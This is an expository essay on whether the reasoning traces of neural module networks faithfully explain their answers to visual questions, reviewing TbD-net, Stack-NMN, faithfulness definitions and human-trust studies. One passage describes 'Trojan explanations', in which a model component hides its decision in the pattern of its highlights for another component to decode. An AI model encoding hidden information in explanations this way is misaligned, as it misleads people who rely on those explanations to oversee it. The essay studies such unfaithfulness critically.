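# Do the reasoning traces of neural module networks explain how they answer questions about images?

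## Module networks and what a faithful explanation would be

In visual question answering, an AI system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to return the right answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task in *VQA* and released about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Many of the answers are only a few words long, which makes them easy to mark, but finding out how a system reached an answer is much harder. An ordinary neural network converts the image and the question into long lists of numbers and maps those to an answer, and a person can interpret almost none of the steps in between.

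Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, observed that questions share parts. For example, "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". So they built a small learned network, called a module, for each recurring operation and assembled the modules anew for every question. In such a system, a parser turns the question into a program, also called a layout, which is a readable arrangement of modules. An executor then runs those modules on the image. The 2015 parser was an off-the-shelf grammar tool followed by fixed rules. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, replaced it with a network that learns to predict the layout.

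For the question "How many black dogs are there?" the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, which runs from the inside out. It finds the dogs, keeps the black ones and counts them. In the networks of Hu and colleagues, the modules pass one another attention maps, which give each region of the image a weight and can be drawn as heat maps. Their `find` module computes a map from words of the question and from image features, the numbers a vision network extracts from the picture. Their `filter` module runs `find` again for the new word and, for each region, keeps the smaller of the new weight and the incoming one. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) instead used an object detector that proposes 36 boxes per image. Each module outputs, for every box, the probability that the box belongs in its result. `filter`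 multiplies the incoming probabilities by its own scores for "black", and the simplest version of `count` adds up the probabilities it receives. A system's trace is the program together with these intermediate outputs.

The modules learn jointly from end-task supervision, meaning that training supplies the correct final answers but no labels for the steps. The find module, for example, gets no labelled examples of dogs. A module's name is therefore a prediction about what it will learn. Andreas and colleagues called the labels on their modules "a notational convenience", because the module marked "cat" does not start out as a cat recogniser and acquires its behaviour as a by-product of training. Hu and colleagues likewise named each module for its potential function and left its behaviour unrestricted, though they described the resulting architectures as interpretable.

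### How many black dogs are there?

Suppose the photograph shows two black dogs and one brown dog on a sofa, and the detector has drawn a box around each dog and another around the sofa. Three different networks receive the question, and each displays the program count(filter[black](find[dogs])) and answers 2. The table gives invented box probabilities for each network, in the order black dog, black dog, brown dog, sofa.

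| Network | find[dogs] | filter[black] | count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Bypassing | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 |

The intended network behaves as anyone reading the program would expect. In the collapsed network, find selects only the two black dogs and filter passes them on unchanged, so find does both steps. A module given only the word "dogs" can pick out black ones because modern language encoders compute the numbers for each word from the whole sentence, so the numbers for "dogs" can also encode "black". Training doesn't discourage this, because the answer is right. Subramanian and colleagues documented this kind of collapse of find and filter in a trained network.

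In the bypassing network, find outputs noise. The values filter passes on add up to 1.4, but count still gives the correct answer, 2, because it works from the image features. Whether count can do this depends on which inputs the designer gives it. In the networks of Hu and colleagues, it receives only the attention map. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a more flexible count that takes in the visual features of the boxes, weighted by their probabilities, and warned that such a module could learn to do the work of find and filter by itself. In one of their examples, find gives meaningless probabilities to most boxes, and count still arrives at the correct answer, 3.

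A bypass path is a route by which the image or the question affects the answer without passing through the displayed step. The original module network had an explicit one. Alongside the modules, Andreas and colleagues ran a separate network that processed the whole question and predicted an answer from the wording, and they merged the two predictions. They did this because the parser discarded grammatical cues, such as whether the answer should be "kite" or "kites", and because "brown" is a sensible guess for the colour of a bear when the image is poor. Adding this network raised accuracy on the development portion of the VQA test from 42.7 percent with the modules alone to 54.8 percent.

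### Faithful, plausible and accurate

The terms for sorting these cases come from research on language systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They also make a point that many evaluations had missed: asking people whether an explanation looks right can measure only plausibility, since anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They argue that even a model designed to be readable has to be tested before it can be called "inherently interpretable", and module networks are among the clearest examples of such a design.

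Accuracy is a separate property, and it applies to the answer. If the intended network mistakes a black bin bag for a dog, find selects four boxes, filter keeps three, and the network wrongly answers 3. The trace is still faithful, and it shows where the mistake happened.

A famous example of the opposite case is Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) named their dataset, *CLEVR*, after him. It consists of rendered scenes of simple shapes with machine-generated questions, such as "How many red things are there?", each paired with a program. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) also pairs each generated question with a program, but uses real photographs. In NLVR2, which Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) presented in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*,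 the task is to judge whether a sentence written by a person is true of a pair of photographs.

All three datasets were designed to make guessing less successful, but a model that never received the image still scored 42.1 percent on GQA, compared with 54.1 percent for the strong models of the day. Even a dataset on which guessing never worked would not distinguish the three networks above, because they all use the photograph and answer correctly.

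Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so for some input it will depart from what the model did, and a persistent critic will find that input. They consider collecting such counterexamples unproductive, and would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This approach suits module networks well, because a network might merge find and filter for a phrase as common as "black dogs" but keep the steps separate for "striped umbrellas", and its traces would then be faithful for only some questions.

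### Three questions to ask of a trace

Subramanian and colleagues consider the collapsed network's trace unfaithful because a person reading the program would expect find[dogs] to locate all the dogs. They propose measuring module-wise faithfulness, which is how closely each module's output matches what a human would expect from its name and inputs. In a follow-up the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe this case differently. They argue that the program gives the true causal chain, in which find output two boxes and filter then output the same two, but that people are misled because they infer the modules' behaviour from their names.

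The distinction matters because the two descriptions call for different tests. It helps to ask three separate questions. The naming question is whether each module performs the operation in its name. The dependence question is whether the answer depends on the modules' displayed outputs. The program question is whether the displayed program matches the steps that affected the answer.

We can test naming by comparing a module's output with labels that people have drawn. Testing dependence requires an intervention, which changes one part of the trace while the rest stays fixed. If we set the probability of one black dog to 0 in the output of find, the intended network now answers 1. The collapsed network also answers 1, so it passes on dependence, although it fails on naming. The bypassing network still answers 2, so it fails on dependence, and it also fails on naming.

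A trace can also be correct without being faithful. Suppose an engineer trains the bypassing network further, with labels for find and filter, until its displayed boxes exactly match those of the intended network, but leaves count unchanged. Every displayed module output is now correct, so the trace would get a perfect score when compared with human labels. But count still takes its number from the image features. This is the most convincing of the faulty traces considered so far, yet it doesn't explain where the 2 came from.

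Passing the dependence test does not show that an explanation is faithful either. In their follow-up, Jacovi and Goldberg studied text classifiers in which one component highlights some words and another decides from the highlighted words only. The highlighting component can make the decision itself and encode it in the pattern of the highlights, for example in their position, for the other component to decode. They call this a Trojan explanation. They trained a separate classifier to guess the decisions from the pattern alone, with the text removed. On a two-way sentiment task, it was right between 52 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50. This shows that the pattern carries information about the decision, though they concede it does not prove that the models use it. The same thing could happen in a module network. The count module of Hu and colleagues has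 a separate learned weight for each position in the attention map, so the find module could in principle signal "two" by attending to one corner of the image. Erasing that corner would then change the answer, so the network would pass the dependence test even though it had not located any dogs.

The program question concerns steps that are missing from the displayed program, or that are displayed but idle. In the collapsed network, filter is idle, since replacing it with a module that copies its input leaves the answer to the black-dogs question at 2. In the 2015 design, the program lists three steps but omits a fourth, the separate question network. The modules could all do what they are named for, and the answer could depend on them, while the question network still makes 2 more likely because "how many" questions often have that answer.

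A program can also match the computation but be of little use. For questions about text passages, Subramanian and colleagues let their parser use a module called extract-answer, which predicts the answer directly. A program consisting only of that step is accurate but doesn't explain how the model reached the answer.

### Debugging and trust

An engineer reads a trace to find out which part of the network to repair. Suppose the collapsed network answers 1 when there are two black dogs, because one stands in bright light and looks grey. The trace shows `find` selecting a single box. An engineer who assumes that `find` only locates dogs, as its name suggests, will conclude that the network failed to recognise one and will collect more pictures of that breed, even though the network misjudged the dog's colour. In the bypassing network, even a perfect `find` would leave the answer unchanged,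 so this effort would be wasted.

The stakes can be higher for people who have to act on an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

The experimental evidence on trust in visual answers comes mostly from systems that give explanations in sentences, so it applies to module programs only by analogy. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied such systems with 160 participants. They gave the systems some images in greyscale, showed participants the colour originals, and chose questions that the systems answered correctly with colour and incorrectly without it. Every participant rated both kinds of item, but half saw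 only the answers and half also saw explanations. For the greyscale items, average ratings of the systems' ability to recognise colours, on a five-point scale, were between 1.7 and 1.8 without explanations and between 1.9 and 2.4 with them. These ratings were appropriately low, since all the greyscale answers were wrong, but the explanations raised them even though the systems had no colour information to use.

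The problem is worse when people cannot check the picture, as when a blind user asks about a photograph. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) had participants judge answers without seeing the image. Participants judged better, by 11.1 percentage points, when each explanation came with a score for how well it fitted the image and ruled out other answers. Automated judges are susceptible too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models marking visual answers reject fewer wrong ones, on average, when a plausible explanation is attached.

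## The claim of transparency by design, 2015 to 2018

The early papers on module networks supported their claims of readability mostly with example pictures. In 2015 Andreas and colleagues trained a network on SHAPES, a dataset they had made with 244 yes-or-no questions about small arrangements of coloured shapes, and printed its attention maps for the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" One module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. A third moves the circle map upward, a fourth keeps the area where the two maps overlap, and the last checks whether anything is left. The maps look right, and the network answered 90.6 percent of the test questions correctly. Andreas and colleagues concluded from these results that training on answers alone had divided the work among the modules as intended.

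The case for transparency was much weaker for photographs. An earlier network that processed only the question, not the image, scored 48.8 percent on VQA, about six points more than the modules alone. The full system also included a question network, so its heat map for a photograph may have shown only the lesser of two influences on the answer.

In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) let the network learn to choose among several candidate programs. They printed the map that reached the last module for three photographs. In two, the map covers the right thing (an ear and a woman's clothing) and the answer is correct. They observed that the network generally learns to focus on the correct region, with a broad margin around it. But they conceded in a footnote that the behaviour of the basic functions is unknown. The question's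 wording could also affect the answer without passing through the modules, because the network added a learned function of the wording to the modules' output before choosing an answer.

Hu and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2017. Their network slightly outscored the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, and they called it more interpretable because people can see its reasoning procedure. Two of their printed CLEVR examples complicate this claim. In one, a `find` module that should locate a red metallic object also uses the word "right", which belongs to the next step. They suggest that the network uses the word to focus its search on the left half of the picture, since a later module will move to the right of whatever `find` returns. They present this as a strength, and it probably does help accuracy, but the name `find` doesn't fully describe what the module does here. In the other example,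 a round of trial-and-error training added a `filter` step to the program, which corrected the answer by removing attention from empty background before the final comparison. The displayed program is the one that ran, but nothing in the question corresponds to the added step.

### Accuracy at the cost of readable steps

CLEVR questions can need programs of 20 steps, and the network of Hu and colleagues answered 83.7 percent of them correctly. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, reached 96.9 percent, above the 92.6 percent that human workers scored. They did it with generic modules. Every module that takes one input has the same architecture, two layers of convolution, and only its learned weights make it a filter or a count. (A convolution computes each cell of a grid from a small patch of cells in the previous grid.)

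These modules pass each other a 14-by-14 grid with 128 numbers in each cell, 25,088 numbers in all, which nobody can read as a picture. Each one-input module also adds its input to its output, a standard way to aid training. A step named `filter[red]` can therefore pass on everything it received, including information about green objects, and later modules may do the filtering instead.

To find out what the modules had learned, Johnson and colleagues computed heat maps from gradients, which measure how much a small change in a number would change the answer scores. The maps show the size of this effect for each cell of the last grid. In their figure, each question adds one module to the previous one, and the maps come to highlight the right objects as conditions are added. Each map comes from the end of a separate program, although the row looks like the successive steps of one computation.

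They also swapped single modules, such as purple for blue or left for right, and both the answer and the map changed drastically. They say this demonstrates "that the individual modules do in fact perform their intended functions". The swaps are good evidence that the answer depends on which modules the program contains, but much weaker evidence about what any one module outputs, because all the maps come from the last step.

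Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, applied the same technique to an earlier step. In their example program, one step attends to a brown cylinder and a later module queries its colour. The gradient map for the cylinder step was unreliable, and it changed when they replaced the later module with one that queries size. The cylinder step had computed the same thing both times, since it runs first and receives nothing from the later module.

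The chain rule of calculus explains why. Call the answer score s, the output of the cylinder step h₁ and the output of the query module h₂. Then

∂s/∂h₁ = ∂s/∂h₂ × ∂h₂/∂h₁

Both factors describe what later parts of the network do with h₁, not how the cylinder step produced it. In a longer program, the product has a factor for every later module. At the last grid, only the final classifier's factor remains, which fits what Mascharka and colleagues observed, that gradient maps can be reasonable there.

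A gradient map for an earlier step shows which cells matter to the rest of the program, not what the step selected, and colour and size may well depend on different cells. This demonstration is a single figure, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) provided broader evidence the same year in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They tested existing methods for highlighting the parts of an input that matter to a prediction. Some produced maps that depended on neither the trained model nor the process that generated the data, much as an edge detector outlines the objects in any picture. They warned that judging such maps only by eye can mislead.

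### Inside the Transparency by Design network

Mascharka and colleagues wanted to combine the accuracy of the generic modules with the readable maps of the earlier networks. Their Transparency by Design network, or TbD-net, keeps the program generator and the list of operations from Johnson and colleagues but redesigns the modules. Most of the new modules output a single attention map, with one weight for each cell of the image grid, so the next module receives 196 numbers instead of 25,088. The network uses these maps to compute its answer, and they can be displayed without calculating gradients.

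For the question "How many large metal cylinders are there?", three Attention modules filter the image, one each for "large", "metal" and "cylinder". Each module multiplies the image features in every cell by that cell's weight in the map it receives, runs the result through two convolutional layers, and condenses it into a new map. The first module receives a map of ones, so it works on the whole image.

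An Attention module ends with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes the value of each cell separately into the range from 0 to 1. In 2016 Andreas and colleagues had used a softmax, which rescales the whole map so that its weights add up to 1. With a softmax, an object's weight depends on what else is in the scene. A single dog can have a weight of 1, but three equally clear dogs get a third each, whereas a sigmoid can give each of them a weight of 1. Adding up the softmax weights therefore gives 1 for any number of dogs.

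The And and Or modules have no learned parameters. In each cell, And takes the smaller of two weights and Or takes the larger, as in the networks of Hu and colleagues. If the incoming maps are right, these two modules perform the logical operations they are named after.

Relate modules handle spatial relations. Given a map of a purple cylinder, `Relate[right]` has to highlight everything to the cylinder's right, including the far edge of the picture. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution carries information only one cell in each direction, so Mascharka and colleagues used dilated convolutions, which skip over cells to reach further. Five in a row, with reaches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1, carry information 16 cells. That is enough to cross the 14-by-14 grid of their first version but not the 28-by-28 grid of the final one, where an object at one edge cannot affect the weights at the opposite edge. They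 nevertheless describe the module as covering the entire image.

The most complex module is Same. `Same[color]` finds the cell with the highest weight in the incoming map, takes that cell's 128 image features, and multiplies them by the features of every cell in the grid. Where two objects share a colour, the features that encode colour should be high for both, so their products should be high too. A final layer turns these products into a map. This layer also receives the incoming map so that it can leave out the original object, which CLEVR does not count as having the same colour as itself. An earlier design modelled on Relate had performed poorly. *Transparency by Design* suggests this was because it could not keep track of the reference object.

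Programs end with modules that, unlike Attention modules, output a grid with 128 numbers per cell. Query modules begin like Attention modules and extract a property such as colour from the attended region. The same design handles counting and questions about whether something exists. Compare modules merge two of these grids into another, for example to judge whether two objects are the same size. A classifier converts the last grid into an answer.

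Mascharka and colleagues stress that TbD-net has to use its attention maps, whereas in their view the network of Hu and colleagues could learn to ignore its own. TbD-net's Attention, Relate and Query modules first multiply the image features by the map, so a cell with weight 0 contributes nothing. The contrast doesn't hold for `count`, which receives only the map in the network of Hu and colleagues but receives image features weighted by the map in TbD-net.

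### Cleaning and scoring the maps

The first TbD-net scored 98.7 percent on CLEVR. Its maps put high weights on the right objects and none on the wrong ones, but they also had faint weights scattered over the background. Mascharka and colleagues suspected that the Query modules could ignore these background areas because they contained no objects, so training on the answers never pushed their weights to zero. They added an L1 penalty, a small term in the training loss proportional to the total weight in the maps.

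They also noticed that the maps blurred objects standing close together. In one example, the network had to attend to a narrow space between two objects. It marked the space only coarsely and mistook a cylinder for a sphere. With a grid of 28 by 28 cells, it identified the cylinder correctly.

To score the maps, they generated 1,000 images and 10,000 questions with the CLEVR software, which records the position of every object. For each Attention module, they checked whether the centre of mass of each attended region fell on an object that the module should have selected. Precision is the share of attended regions that pass this check, and recall is the share of correct objects that the maps pick out.

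| Version of TbD-net | CLEVR accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With penalty | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With penalty and finer grid | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Precision more than doubled with the penalty, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Accuracy rose to 99.1 percent only with the finer grid. MIT News' *Artificial intelligence system uses transparent, human-like reasoning to solve problems* credits the improvement to transparency, since the researchers could see in the maps where things went wrong. The maps did help them diagnose the resolution problem, but removing the noise did not improve accuracy by itself.

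The noise is important because it shows that a network can answer accurately even when its maps are poor. The first network, trained on answers, was right 98.7 percent of the time, although more than half of the regions it marked were wrong, mostly because they lay on the background. (On foreground objects alone, precision was already 0.95.) The second network's maps are clean partly because it had an extra training goal that concerned the maps themselves, and they do not show whether the first network used its faint weights. Mascharka and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, but only as an intuition. They could have checked it by setting the first network's background weights to zero and seeing whether its answers changed, but they report no such check.

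Faint weights can carry information. Researchers have studied this in concept-based models, which first predict concepts that people have named, such as "has wings", and then predict the answer from those. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how such models often encode additional information about the input in their concept values because it improves accuracy, so the answer no longer depends on the concepts alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of this leakage, in which a concept value carries more information about the answer than the concept's true label does. Values between 0 and 1 can carry more of this extra information than a strict yes or no, and a TbD-net map contains hundreds of such values.

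The scores also cover only part of what the paper claims. They apply only to the Attention modules, and for Relate and Same the paper gives just a few example maps. The test uses the centre of a region, so it doesn't measure how well the region fits the object. The scenes are rendered, so the software supplies the true positions. For photographs, people have to supply them, a task that Subramanian and colleagues took on in 2020.

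### A cube module that misses cubes

Mascharka and colleagues define transparency as the ability to examine each module's intermediate output and understand its behaviour at a high level. They count an output as interpretable if it highlights the correct regions of the image, which makes correctness part of the definition. A network that attends to the wrong object would therefore count as less transparent, even if its attention map clearly shows the mistake, although an engineer needs the map most when the network is wrong.

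The best example in "Transparency by Design" uses CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR. In its training scenes, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. A second set of scenes swaps the two palettes. After training on the first set, TbD-net answered 98.8 percent of questions correctly on familiar combinations and 75.4 percent on swapped ones. The attention maps show why accuracy fell: the module for "cube" misses a cyan cube and puts some weight on a brown cylinder, so it had evidently learned a mixture of shape and colour. The module for "brown" correctly marks both a sphere and a cylinder, although the network had never seen a brown cylinder. Across many objects, the network identified shape with a probability of 0.90 in familiar combinations and 0.22 in swapped ones. For colour, the probabilities were 0.91 and 0.84. After further training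 on 30,000 questions from the second set, accuracy rose to 96.3 percent on that set and was 96.9 percent on the first.

Here the maps revealed a fault that accuracy on the familiar scenes had hidden, which is the paper's strongest evidence for their value. But on those familiar scenes, the "cube" maps would have highlighted cubes and scored well, even though the module had learned something narrower than its name. Johnson and colleagues had found a similar drop in their own network, from 96.6 to 73.7 percent, and had explained it the same way: if a network never sees a red cube, nothing in its training establishes that "red" refers to the colour and not the shape. Researchers later treated this as a general problem in the theory of reasoning shortcuts.

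### Routes the design closes and leaves open

Outside the paper, the claims were broader. MIT News wrote that TbD-net displays its "thought process" and quoted Mascharka as saying that it provides interpretable outputs at every stage. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's project page, *Transparency by Design Network*, suggested that such insight could lead to systems users can trust to make correct decisions. A technology-transfer leaflet from the laboratory (2021) describes the maps as the regions that the model finds important at each step. Calling a region important implies that the model depends on it, but the published scores measure only whether the maps fall on the right objects. As for trust, *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) noted that existing work had called module networks more interpretable without human studies to support the claim.

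TbD-net's architecture alone partly settles the dependence question. It has no separate question network, so the wording of a question affects the answer only through the program. The choice of the last module still reveals the type of question, so the network could guess a common colour when the question is about colour. Such guessing can have only limited success on CLEVR, where a network that processed only the question scored 47.0 percent in the comparison by Johnson and colleagues.

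The design also prevents one module from performing the next module's step for a particular question. The Attention module for "large" receives image features and a map but no words, so its input doesn't indicate whether "metal" comes next. By contrast, the `find` module of Hu and colleagues could pick up the word "right" because it had access to the whole question.

The same restriction applies to `count`. It receives image features, but only the map shows which objects the question is about. If the maps were meaningless, `count` could not distinguish a question about metal cylinders from one about rubber spheres. Unlike the bypassing network in the example with the dogs, a TbD-net could not count correctly with such maps, so the maps must influence the answer.

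How they influence it remains open. The information about which objects to count could be encoded in small weights or in slight differences between large ones, much like the Trojan explanations Jacovi and Goldberg describe. The L1 penalty discourages large amounts of stray weight but does not rule out such an encoding.

The image features can also let through information that the attention map is meant to exclude. They come from a deep image-recognition network, whose stacked convolutions mix information from neighbouring areas, so the features of one cell also describe its surroundings. A weight of 0 on an object removes the object's own cells but can leave traces of it in the cells nearby. If the map wrongly marked a sphere beside the cube in question, `Query[color]` might still pick up the colour of the cube. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural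 Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that only a fraction of the area that could influence a unit effectively does so, and that the influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve. This suggests that the problem is mostly local and most likely to arise between objects that nearly touch.

The last steps of the program have no readable trace. Mascharka and colleagues accept that the outputs of Query and Compare are hard to visualise, but they see no problem with this because no region of an image corresponds to "what shape". They are right that a heat map would be the wrong display, but these steps still go unexplained, which breaks the promise of interpretable outputs at every stage. If the question is whether there are more red spheres than blue cubes, the maps can show the spheres and the cubes, but the network counts and compares them in grids of 128 numbers per cell. If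 both maps are right and the answer is wrong, an engineer cannot tell from the trace whether the network miscounted or compared the counts incorrectly. Other systems avoid this by running such steps as ordinary code on a symbolic description of the scene.

A more direct test was possible because the released code runs the modules one at a time, so anyone can edit a map before the next module receives it. In the paper's opening example, TbD-net counts two large metal cylinders. If `count` uses the displayed weights as a reader would assume, erasing one cylinder from the last map should lower the answer to 1, and marking a rubber sphere in its place should raise it back to 2. Mascharka and colleagues report no such experiment.

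## What people could learn from the traces, 2016 to 2020

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018), Hu, Andreas, Darrell and Saenko used paid participants to test whether people who study a network's maps learn anything about the network. Mascharka and colleagues had not tested this with their own maps.

Their system, Stack-NMN, was also designed to learn without expert layouts, which are correct programs supplied with the training questions. Earlier networks depended on these layouts. Without them, the 2017 network of Hu and colleagues fell from 83.7 to 69.0 percent on CLEVR, and the network of Johnson and colleagues failed to train at all. Those networks had to pick one module at each step, and training cannot improve an all-or-nothing choice by small adjustments. Stack-NMN instead runs every module at each step and averages the results, using weights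 that training can adjust gradually.

### A program in which every module runs

At each step t, a controller reads the question and produces two sets of weights. One set covers the words of the question and determines what the modules look for. The other, w(t), covers the nine modules and adds up to 1. All nine modules then run, whatever their weights.

The modules exchange attention maps through a memory stack, a pile from which a module can take only the top item. `Filter` and `Transform` (which handles relations such as "right of") each take one map and put a new one in its place, while `Compare` takes two. Since every module starts from the same stack, each step produces nine different versions of it, and the network averages them:

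A(t+1) = Σₘ wₘ(t) × Aₘ(t)

Here Aₘ(t) is the stack after module m runs. If `Filter` has a weight of 0.9 and `Transform` 0.1, the new top map is 0.9 times the output of `Filter` plus 0.1 times the output of `Transform`. Training can then shift weight gradually from one module to another.

The answer is also a mixture. At every step, two modules, `Answer` and `Compare`, score every possible answer. The network multiplies these scores by the modules' weights and adds up the results over the whole program.

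The display is much simpler, showing the highest-weighted module at each step, the resulting map and the words with the most attention. A reader therefore sees one program, although the network ran a weighted blend of many. For example, the display may show `Find` at the first step, but `Answer` has run too. The stack starts with a uniform map, so `Answer` works from the encoded question and an average of the entire image. Its prediction counts towards the final answer through this bypass path, in proportion to its weight.

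### How much the display leaves out

The Stack-NMN researchers used entropy to measure how the weight was spread across modules. Entropy is 0 when one module has all the weight and 0.69 when two modules share it equally. After training, the average entropy was 0.082 without expert layouts and 0.000075 with them. The researchers equate these averages to a single module having more than 98 percent and more than 99.99 percent of the weight, respectively.

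However, the average would also be 0.082 if the network divided about one step in eight evenly between two modules and used a single module at every other step. At the evenly split steps, the display would omit half of what the network did.

They also removed everything the display omits by giving the top module a weight of 1 and the rest 0 during testing. Accuracy was then 90.0 percent for the network trained without expert layouts and 94.8 percent for the one trained with them. They do not specify which training runs these figures belong to. The losses are 3.0 and 1.8 points compared with networks trained only to answer questions (93.0 and 96.6 percent), and 3.9 and 1.7 points compared with networks that also learned to locate objects from descriptions (93.9 and 96.5 percent).

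This is an intervention on the program question, and the result is mostly favourable because the displayed modules are enough for the great majority of correct answers. The loss with expert layouts is odd, however. If the top module already had 99.99 percent of the weight, removing the rest should change almost nothing, yet at least 17 answers in every thousand went from right to wrong. Steps with evenly split weights are too rare to explain this. An average of 0.000075 allows at most one such step in about 9,000, and programs average fewer than 12 steps, so little more than one question in a thousand could contain one. Unless the two accuracies come from different runs, very small weights must have determined some answers. This is possible because the scores have no upper limit, and a score of 1,000 with a weight of 0.01 still adds 10 to the total.

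### Two tests with people

For comparison, the researchers used MAC, a network by Hudson and Manning that repeats one general-purpose unit 12 times. Each step computes attention over words and image regions, but MAC has no named modules.

In the clarity test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 200 examples from each network, with the trace and the answer, and rated how well they could understand the steps on a scale from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the prediction test, they saw the trace without the answer and judged whether the network would get the question right. The examples included 100 successes and 100 failures from each network, so guessing would be right half the time.

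| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions | 95% interval | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6 to 61.4 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8 to 69.2 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6 to 63.4 | 98.9% |

Both versions of Stack-NMN looked far clearer than MAC. On prediction, only the version without expert layouts has an interval that excludes chance, though MAC's barely includes it. All three intervals overlap. Their widths match 200 independent judgements per network, which implies 109 correct for Stack-NMN with expert layouts, 125 without them, and 113 for MAC. The 8-point gap between the two Stack-NMN versions has a 95 percent interval of about −2 to 18, so it could be luck.

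The traces that people rated clearest did not reliably help them predict better than chance whether the model would succeed or fail. The paper's abstract states that users can better predict this, but the data support that claim for at most one of the model's two versions.

Another weakness of the clarity ratings is that people may have been rating brevity and labels. MAC's traces had 12 steps, more than the average Stack-NMN program, and carried no module names. Showing people Stack-NMN's maps with the names removed would separate these influences from the maps.

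Other studies of prediction used ordinary attention networks, without modules, and their results conflict. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 workers to predict either whether a network would answer correctly or what it would answer. On the first task, newcomers were right 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for always guessing "correct". Feedback on 50 practice examples raised their accuracy by 13.1 points. Attention maps, gradient heat maps and confidence bars made no significant difference, with or without feedback. The researchers say in a footnote that when they piloted the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

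The heat maps did, however, contain information related to failure that people did not pick up. A small network given the question and the gradient heat maps predicted failures with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent when it was given general image features instead.

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, found a benefit on a different task. Participants ranked four types of question, such as counting and recognising actions, by how well a network handled them. For one network, attention maps raised the final correlation with the true ranking from 0.61 to 0.92. For the other, the rise from 0.76 to 0.81 was not significant. Each group had only ten people, and the two groups without maps differed by 0.15, so the size of the effect is uncertain. People may find it easier to learn from maps what a network is generally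 good at than to spot an individual mistake.

Greater trust would be a separate outcome. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran human studies on tasks where attention weights agree with other measures of importance, and still concluded that using attention as an explanation was unsuitable for building trust and reliance.

### Did the network imitate its training programs?

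The Stack-NMN researchers conjecture that expert layouts seemed to make failures harder to predict because a network that learns from them may simply reproduce them. The intuitive program it displays then "may not actually be how it is solving the problem". When a network is trained without expert layouts, only the need to answer correctly shapes the layouts it produces.

Their own measurements complicate this conjecture. With expert layouts, the displayed modules had nearly all the weight, and removing the others reduced accuracy less than it did without expert layouts. The displayed program is therefore closer to what the network ran. If the conjecture is right, the mismatch must be inside the modules, as in the collapsed network, where `filter` does nothing because `find` has already done the filtering.

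Another possible explanation is that the network with expert layouts makes half as many mistakes, 3.5 percent against 7, and the ones that remain may be harder for anybody to spot. To rule this out, researchers could repeat the prediction test on questions that both networks get wrong and questions that both get right. To test the conjecture directly, they could replace one `Filter` or `Transform` step at a time with `NoOp`, the module that does nothing, using questions whose correct answer depends on that step. If the network with expert layouts keeps its answer more often than the other network does, some steps in its program do not affect its answers. Researchers could also score how well the modules' maps match the modules' names, as Mascharka and colleagues did.

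Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) provide evidence in *Systematic Generalization* that such a mismatch is possible. They asked yes-or-no questions about scattered letters and digits, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. One layout was a tree, with a module for each of the two characters in the question and a third to relate them, and another ran the same three modules in a chain. The chain had little difficulty when training covered every pair of characters. When training covered only some pairs, the chain did barely better than chance on the rest. The tree was almost perfect on them, even if each character on the left had appeared with only one partner in training.

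So modules can adapt to an unsuitable program well enough to answer familiar kinds of questions. A score of 96.5 percent on CLEVR doesn't rule this out, because CLEVR's test questions resemble its training questions.

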